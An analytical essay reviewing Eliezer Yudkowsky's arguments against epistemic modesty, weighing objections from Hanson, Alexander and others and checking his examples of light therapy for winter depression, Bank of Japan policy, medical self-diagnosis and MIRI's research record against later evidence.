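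Probability theory supports him, because a good estimate uses all the relevant evidence. Suppose 10% of people who think they can judge better than a field's experts are right, and 80% of those who are right would pass a certain test, compared with 20% of those who are wrong. Someone who passes should raise their estimate of their own chance of being right from 10% to about 31%. The rule would wrongly leave it at 10%. Lewis doesn't hold the rule in this form, though. He already gives more weight to people with better records, and he would point out that 31% is still less than an even chance.

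### Aumann's theorem

The most formal argument about disagreement is a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Two ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities cannot have common knowledge that they disagree. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen extended the result to weaker assumptions. Yudkowsky accepts the result and agrees that if he and a trusted peer fully understand each other and still disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake.

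Yudkowsky denies that people should therefore try to agree. Aumann's reasoners end up agreeing because each treats the other's estimate as evidence, and neither aims for a compromise. In Finney's coin example, both observers start at 50% and end up agreeing on 100%. Yudkowsky adds that an all-knowing mind would be nearly certain about everything, but people don't gain knowledge by making themselves feel more certain.

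Yudkowsky does defer to a few people. He once wanted to write a careful script to teach people to ignore sunk costs, the money or effort they have already spent and can't recover. His colleague Anna Salamon heard his reasons and still thought they should find some volunteers and improvise. Outsiders comparing their records at the time would have backed him, but the script took two months and failed. He concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and he now hesitates to disagree with her once she has heard him out. He treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly, but not people in general, because he thinks the world would look very different if the average person reasoned as well as these two.

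This is a fair reading of the theorem, which applies only to people who meet its conditions. But Yudkowsky learned about Salamon by working with her for months, which a newspaper reader can't do with a central banker. The theorem also doesn't specify how much the reader should discount the opinion of someone she has never tested.

### Fear and status

Yudkowsky also thinks modesty is popular partly because people fear failure and partly because they care about status. As an example of the fear, he describes a would-be startup founder who thought he needed months of study before applying for programming jobs, when he could have tried one interview and seen what happened. On status, he thinks many people feel offended when someone of low rank attempts something important, and that they mistake a claim about incentives for a claim to superiority. He believes people made this mistake when he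 compared MIRI with academia.

Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, was unconvinced. In his *Book Review* he imagines John, who has never taken a math class but says he has solved P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science. People who doubt John may be applying a rule that usually works, and sometimes misapplying it, rather than defending a hierarchy. Yudkowsky says he hears many accusations of overconfidence and few of underconfidence, but this could also be because overconfidence is more common or more harmful. Yudkowsky's theory may still describe some people accurately, but it can't show that modesty is mistaken, which is why he argues against the doctrine first and discusses its psychology afterward.

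### Hanson's objection

Hanson thinks the book's account of broken institutions is excellent but does little to support the attack on modesty. He starts his argument in *Why Be Contrarian?* by agreeing with Yudkowsky that experts inside institutions have to please other people, so their official advice can be worse than what they know. For example, highway officials sometimes choose which exits to put on signs in order to placate residents who want less traffic, and a driver with a GPS can find a better route. Hanson thinks official advisers also recommend too much medicine, schooling and active investing.

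The driver doesn't have to disagree with anyone about the roads, though, because the officials may also know that her route is faster. An institution's failure explains how she can do better than its advice by acting directly, but not why informed people disagree about facts or which of them is right. If two economists dispute a policy, an amateur who wants to pick the right one reliably must judge whose reasoning to trust better than both of them do, not just better than the general public does.

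As evidence of his own good judgment, Yudkowsky says that he has learned Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities, and has practiced avoiding common biases. Hanson replies that Yudkowsky gives no empirical evidence that people with such habits are better judges, or that the difference is large enough to justify the disagreements he recommends. In the earlier calculation, passing the test was evidence of good judgment because 80% of good judges passed and only 20% of the others did. If 80% of both groups had learned Bayes's rule, knowing it would not be evidence that Yudkowsky is a good judge. Hanson adds that people on many sides of many disputes believe they care more about the truth than their opponents do, and most of them must be wrong.

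This is the most serious gap in the chapter, because choosing between experts is what Yudkowsky expects readers to do most often. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Hanson asks too much of amateurs. He argued that they need only some observation or analysis that the experts' opinions don't already reflect, even if they reason no better than the experts. That argument works for a patient who has noticed something about her own symptoms, but less well in a published dispute between economists, where both sides have usually read every argument the amateur has.

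Mowshowitz also declared a list of rights, including the right to disagree with someone who has all your facts and better judgment. Sarah Constantin responded in *The Right to Be Wrong* (2017) that people who exercise this right will usually be wrong. She thinks the right makes sense as a claim that others shouldn't punish mistakes, or that original work requires guesses that may fail. Neither claim gives an amateur a reason to expect to be correct, so Hanson's question remains unanswered.

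Incentives can sometimes help an outsider judge a dispute between economists. If those on one side would lose their standing by admitting an error, the outsider has some reason to discount their confidence. Hanson similarly suggests that where people are afraid to contradict prestigious experts, those willing to side with less prestigious critics may be right more often. He thinks this supports only part of Yudkowsky's position, which often favors high-status experts over low-status ones. An outsider would also need to examine the critics' incentives, since dissent can bring attention and money too.

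Hanson later proposed his own method in *How to Be a Usually Right Contrarian*. He looks for places where the consensus of one field contradicts the consensus of another, and works out which field is more likely to be right. At least one of them must be wrong, so disagreeing with a consensus is unavoidable. In *Three Kinds of Contrarian*, he contrasts dissent based on specific data and theory, as in his method, with dissent based on a general mood. He thinks the latter leads to error more often than wisdom. His method still requires choosing between groups of experts, but he says this "often isn't that hard". His evidence is his own intellectual record, so his method is open to much the same objection he made to Yudkowsky's.

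### Avoiding disasters

Yudkowsky says he would take modesty much more seriously if he saw its advocates outperform other people and accomplish great things. Alexander thinks this is the wrong test, because the purpose of modesty is to prevent disasters. His father used to come out of sales presentations for time-shares (part-ownership of a vacation home) convinced that he should buy one. His family reminded him each time that buyers always regretted it, and eventually he accepted that he was probably no exception, even though he had not found a flaw in the sales pitch. Avoiding a bad purchase doesn't look like a great achievement, so Yudkowsky's test would miss most of the benefit of modesty.

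Alexander compares Yudkowsky's argument to an investment book that tells everyone to buy lots of stock because Warren Buffett did. The advice may suit unusually good reasoners, and Yudkowsky expects his readers to be better than average. But readers who overestimate their own reasoning will follow it too. In his book's conclusion, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, Yudkowsky predicts that someone will horribly misuse his advice and admits that he has no good, repeatable exercises for training the skill.

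Cheap tests partly answer Alexander's objection, since they limit the loss from a bad judgment. But a reader commenting below the conclusion points out that even cheap tests add up. The book explains why good ideas may go unused, while someone deciding whether to spend $600 on a test needs to know how likely an unused idea is to be good. If success would be worth $10,000, the test pays only when that chance is above 6%. Suppose that one in 50 promising ideas is good, and that half of the good ones and all of the bad ones go unused. An unused idea then has only about a 1% chance of being good. The book gives readers no way to estimate what share of promising ideas are good.

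Individual judgment is more dangerous when other people share the risk. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group in which any member can launch a project that affects everybody. They show that if all the members mean well and each acts on their own judgment, the group will launch such projects too often. For example, if a project is harmful and each of five people independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as beneficial, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 41%. Even if every member is as competent as any expert, they would do better to consult the others before acting.

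## How the chapter's examples have held up

Yudkowsky says he cherry-picked the book's two opening examples, the Bank of Japan and the light treatment for winter depression. They illustrate how he thinks, but they don't show how often he is right. Since then, researchers have tested a version of the light treatment, and Japan has had years of looser monetary policy. His stories about doctors and about MIRI are harder to check.

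### Light for winter depression

Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, had severe seasonal affective disorder (SAD), depression that recurs in a particular season, usually winter. By 2014 she had tried sitting in front of a small lightbox for an hour a day, without success. The couple considered having her spend winters in South America, and a vacation in Chile did help. Yudkowsky reasoned that if the Sun worked and a lightbox did not, the next thing to try was more light. He hung 65 LED bulbs in the living room and another 65 in her bedroom, each about as bright as an ordinary 60-watt bulb. The bulbs cost about $600 in total.

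Yudkowsky had looked online for a study of this idea and found none. Someone inclined to modesty might have taken that as a sign of a hidden flaw. Yudkowsky calls this argument "Chesterton's Absence of a Fence", meaning that if a fence here were a good idea, somebody would already have built one. He was not persuaded, because friends who had dealt with medical research had led him to doubt that researchers test simple ideas thoroughly.

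In the winter of 2015 Brienne's symptoms mostly went away, although the bedroom lights had to come on at 7:30 a.m., before she woke. The next winter she spent most of her time under fewer lights and improved only partly, but she still suffered much less than before the treatment and had no suicidal thoughts. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "moderately surprised" if the treatment worked reliably, because most treatments for depression don't, but he predicted that it would work often enough to be worth trying for other people with severe, treatment-resistant SAD.

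This is fairly good evidence about one person, since Brienne did better in the winter when she had more light. But *The Role of Water-Soluble Vitamins and Vitamin D in Prevention and Treatment* (Jahan-Mihan, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) points out that the severity of SAD varies from one episode to the next. People also tend to try drastic remedies after an especially bad spell, when some improvement is likely anyway. And Brienne knew she was getting a treatment, which can itself lift a patient's mood.

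Doctors had already thought of using a bright room. Swedish researchers developed "light rooms" for treatment studies in the 1980s and 1990s, according to *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life with Bright Light* (Rastad, Ulfberg and Lindberg, 2011). Patients sat in them each morning for ten days, reading or talking, at roughly 1,500 to 6,000 lux (a measure of the light reaching a surface). Of 99 Swedish psychiatric departments that answered a survey, 39 offered the treatment.

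The evidence for light rooms was thin, though. Rastad and colleagues count only two published clinical trials up to 2007, and Sweden's agency for reviewing medical treatments judged the evidence insufficient twice. A third trial, *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder* (2008), randomly assigned patients to a light room or a waiting list. Symptoms fell by at least half in 13 of the 24 treated patients and in none of the 24 who waited. Patients on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, so expectations may explain part of the difference.

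Yudkowsky's search had therefore missed a treatment fairly common in another country. His version differed mainly in lighting the patient's home for much of the day. But three trials in about fifteen years are few for such a common illness, which gives some support to his complaint that medicine is slow to test simple ideas.

*100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues, 2022) later tested something very close to what he had done. For four weeks, the trial randomly assigned patients to spend either at least six hours a day in a very brightly lit room at home or 30 minutes a day in front of a standard 10,000-lux lightbox. All 62 patients who started were still available after four weeks, and none reported a significant adverse effect. Both groups improved considerably, and by similar amounts.

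The trial gives no reason to think that a very bright room works better than a lightbox, but it was too small to show that the two work equally well. If the patients were divided evenly, the margin of error for the difference between the groups was about half a standard deviation in either direction. That is large compared with the effect of the whole treatment, since meta-analyses of light therapy for SAD report effect sizes of 0.60 to 1.08, according to Visser, Rus-Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *BioClock*. The trial also had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from light. In an older trial that Visser and colleagues describe, 61% of patients recovered under bright light, but so did 32% of those under dim light.

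It is unclear whether even more light would help. Sandkühler and colleagues found that patients with brighter rooms tended to improve more, and they expect more brightness to make the treatment more effective. But this finding comes from an exploratory analysis within one group, and patients with brighter rooms may have differed in other ways.

The total dose of light may matter as well as its brightness. If dose is intensity multiplied by time, half an hour at 10,000 lux gives 5,000 lux-hours, and six hours in a room at about 830 lux gives the same dose. Extra light may also stop helping beyond some point. Meesters, Dekker and colleagues (2011), in *Low-intensity blue-enriched white light (750 lux) and standard bright light*, gave 22 patients half-hour sessions under either a standard 10,000-lux lamp or a bluer 750-lux one. Depression scores fell by 65% under the standard lamp and 76% under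 the bluer one, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence of such a limit, because each group had just 11 patients and the lamps differed in color.

None of these trials tests what Yudkowsky predicted. He recommended the lights for people whose SAD had resisted treatment, while the lightbox patients in the 2022 trial did well on average. A better test would recruit only people for whom a lightbox had already failed. *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder* (Giordano, Longo and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for another home trial, with parallel beams that imitate sunlight, but it isn't limited to such people either.

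The $600 was still well spent, because the alternative was a winter abroad every year and the couple could find out within one season whether the lights helped. A reasonable chance that they would work for Brienne was enough to justify the experiment, but Yudkowsky would need evidence that bright rooms beat lightboxes to show that medicine had missed a better treatment. The one direct comparison found the two about equal.

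### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky made a much bigger claim about Japan, that its central bank was creating too little money and that this had cost the country trillions of dollars in economic growth. A friend he calls John asked how he could know this, since an aging population, the small share of women in work or heavy regulation might also explain the slump. Less than a month later, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the bank set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky writes that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) then grew by 2.3%, after a downward trend. He concluded that a lack of money had been holding the economy far below its capacity.

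Official data do not support this account. Apart from the Great Recession, real GDP was not falling before 2013. It grew by about 2.0% that year, but the trends in GDP and unemployment did not obviously change when Kuroda took over. The bank was aiming for 2% inflation, but Japan had no sustained rise in inflation until 2022. Prices jumped in April 2014, almost certainly because the government had raised the sales tax.

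Scott Sumner, the economist whose view Yudkowsky had adopted, still thinks the policy helped, and his position is defensible. He points out that share prices rose and that unemployment fell well below its level in the small boom of 2006. He considers real growth a harsh measure because Japan's working-age population was shrinking faster than before. He thinks the clearest effect was on nominal GDP, which is output at current prices and so rises with either growth or inflation. But he considers Yudkowsky's claim of "trillions of dollars" excessive, and he notes that creating money does not change a country's output in the long run.

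A defender of Yudkowsky could argue that the bank never created enough money, since inflation stayed so low. If so, Japan never really tried the policy he wanted, and the growth of 2013 can't confirm his view.

The weak response also surprised many economists. In standard models, a central bank that credibly promises higher inflation gets it almost at once, because people plan for it. The economist Gertler (2017), in *Rethinking the Power of Forward Guidance*, writes that the policy had "only very limited success" in raising inflation. In early 2013 people expected long-run inflation of about 1%. Their expectations rose slowly and then sank again after a recession and a fall in commodity prices. Gertler suggests that people who had never lived with stable 2% inflation needed to see it before they believed in it. He adds that bad monetary policy could no longer explain Japan's stagnation.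 His role as an outside adviser to the bank is a reason for some caution, but he was also admitting the disappointing results of a policy many economists had favored.

The bank has since reviewed its record. In *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*, its governor, Ueda (2024), said that its unconventional measures had raised economic activity and prices "to some extent", although their effects were uncertain. The review estimated the gain at 1.3% to 1.8% of GDP, according to investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024). For an economy of about $5 trillion, that is $65 billion to $90 billion a year, which would take 11 to 15 years to add up to $1 trillion.

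A better policy, or an earlier start, might have done more. One commenter on Yudkowsky's first chapter notes that between 1992 and 2007, output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year in Japan and 2.0% in the United States. If Japan had kept pace, it would have ended the period with about 9% more output, or roughly $450 billion a year. At that scale, the losses from monetary policy would reach trillions of dollars within a few years, but only if the policy caused most of the gap, which John doubted.

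Even if Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the mistake, the example does little to settle the dispute over modesty. Another commenter on the same chapter points out that he chose economists who already had good records of prediction. Someone who could not follow their arguments could have sided with them for that reason alone. While writing the chapter, Yudkowsky also discovered that Nobel laureates had criticized the bank and that earlier Japanese governments had hinted that it should print more money. A better test of the two sides would be a case in which an amateur had only their own argument and every expert with a good record disagreed.

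Yudkowsky replies that he never claimed to be a lone genius. He argues that a major central bank can get something wrong for years while prominent economists explain the mistake, so people shouldn't be surprised when it happens. This is reasonable, and modest people could accept it, but it doesn't show that he can reliably tell which critics to believe. He had earlier endorsed the science writer Gary Taubes's theories about the causes of obesity, and he says he turned out to be badly wrong. Deferring to people with good records can fail too. In 2016 Yudkowsky sided with a group of unusually accurate forecasters in two large bets, one against Donald Trump winning the presidency and one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, and lost both.

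### Checking a doctor's diagnosis

In chapter 4, Yudkowsky tells one story about trusting medicine too little and another about trusting it too much. In the first, his girlfriend at the time had a headache and began to see blobs of color. When she drew them, the left and right sides did not match. Yudkowsky thought this might mean damage to one side of her brain, and he knew that doctors have to treat a stroke within hours. The emergency room staff did not seem worried and left her waiting for a couple of hours, and the cause turned out to be her first migraine.

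Yudkowsky blames his reading, which had covered unusual kinds of brain damage but not the ordinary complaints that bring people to emergency rooms. He had noticed a symptom that fits a stroke but didn't know how well it also fits a migraine. Suppose 1% of patients like her are having a stroke, and such lopsided patterns appear in 90% of strokes and 60% of other cases. Seeing the pattern should then raise the chance of a stroke only to about 1.5%. Going to the hospital was still sensible, because a stroke is dangerous enough to rule out even when unlikely. His mistake was thinking he had spotted something the staff had missed.

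The second story is about Yudkowsky's dandruff. A dermatologist diagnosed eczema and prescribed a steroid cream for bad spells. The cream did not cure the dandruff, and Yudkowsky assumed that nothing else would. Eight years later it seemed to get worse while he was experimenting with his ketogenic drink. He read on diet blogs that a fungus called Candida often causes dandruff and feeds on ketones, and then learned that ketoconazole, an antifungal drug, kills it. He also found a paper reporting that shampoo with 2% ketoconazole works far better than shampoo with 1%. He believed that American shops sold only the 1% shampoo, so he ordered the 2% shampoo from Thailand, and the dandruff soon stopped being a problem.

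The 2% shampoo was in fact available in the United States, but only on prescription, so he might have got it by seeing a doctor again. The theory that led him to the treatment was probably also wrong, although the treatment worked. Dermatologists usually link dandruff to a different fungus, Malassezia, which ketoconazole also kills.

The story also reflects less badly on the dermatologist than it seems to. Doctors often treat the most likely cause first and rely on the patient to come back if that fails. Yudkowsky did not go back, so he knew the cream had failed and the dermatologist did not. A patient's own research is most likely to be useful when the patient knows something important that the doctor doesn't. Yudkowsky could also test his conclusion safely, since medicated shampoo is cheap and he would soon see whether it worked. He had none of these advantages with his girlfriend's headache,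 since nobody had yet tried a treatment and a wrong guess could have been disastrous.

Yudkowsky concludes that doctors vary a great deal in how competent they are compared with what he can find out online. He therefore checks important diagnoses and treatments but tries not to trust himself too much either. For example, when a doctor warned him that too much medium-chain triglyceride oil could strain his liver, he looked it up and decided that she had probably confused it with other saturated fats. Checking seems a sensible habit, especially if the patient takes what they find back to the doctor. But a few stories from one patient can't show how often checking helps, and people probably remember the times they were right more easily than the times they worried over nothing.

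### MIRI and academic research

Academics often complain about the pressure to publish. Yudkowsky thought MIRI could escape it by living on donations. That freedom explains why MIRI could attempt work that a university department might avoid, but it doesn't show whether the work turned out better.

MIRI chose a neglected subject. Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015 many people were trying to make artificial intelligence more capable, but almost nobody was working on alignment, the problem of designing systems whose goals stay safe as the systems become more powerful. Interest in alignment later grew considerably, so the earlier lack of academic research was a poor reason to think there was nothing useful to do.

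Its results, such as Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, are harder to judge. A commenter on his first chapter recalls that the philosopher David Chalmers once sent Yudkowsky's paper on the subject to about half a dozen leading decision theorists, and that none was impressed. This account is secondhand, and the test was small and informal. The theorists may also have judged the paper by academic standards that Yudkowsky thinks are partly mistaken. Still, Gregory Lewis recommends showing an argument to experts and seeing whether they change their minds, and nothing in the commenter's account suggests that these experts did.

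MIRI's later record is also mixed. At the end of 2020 it reported limited progress on the research directions it had started in 2017, and it has since shifted its emphasis toward policy and public communication. This doesn't show that its incentives were bad, because the problem may have been too hard for anyone, and nobody can know what the same researchers would have achieved at a university.

Robin Hanson also points out that MIRI must still act through institutions. Relying on donors doesn't remove the problems that Yudkowsky describes in chapter 3, since most donors can't judge technical research for themselves, much as a used-car buyer can't judge the car. Academic journals have many faults, but they require researchers to show their work to other specialists. A group that publishes less is freer to pursue a long project, but its donors have less chance to find out whether the project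 is going well.
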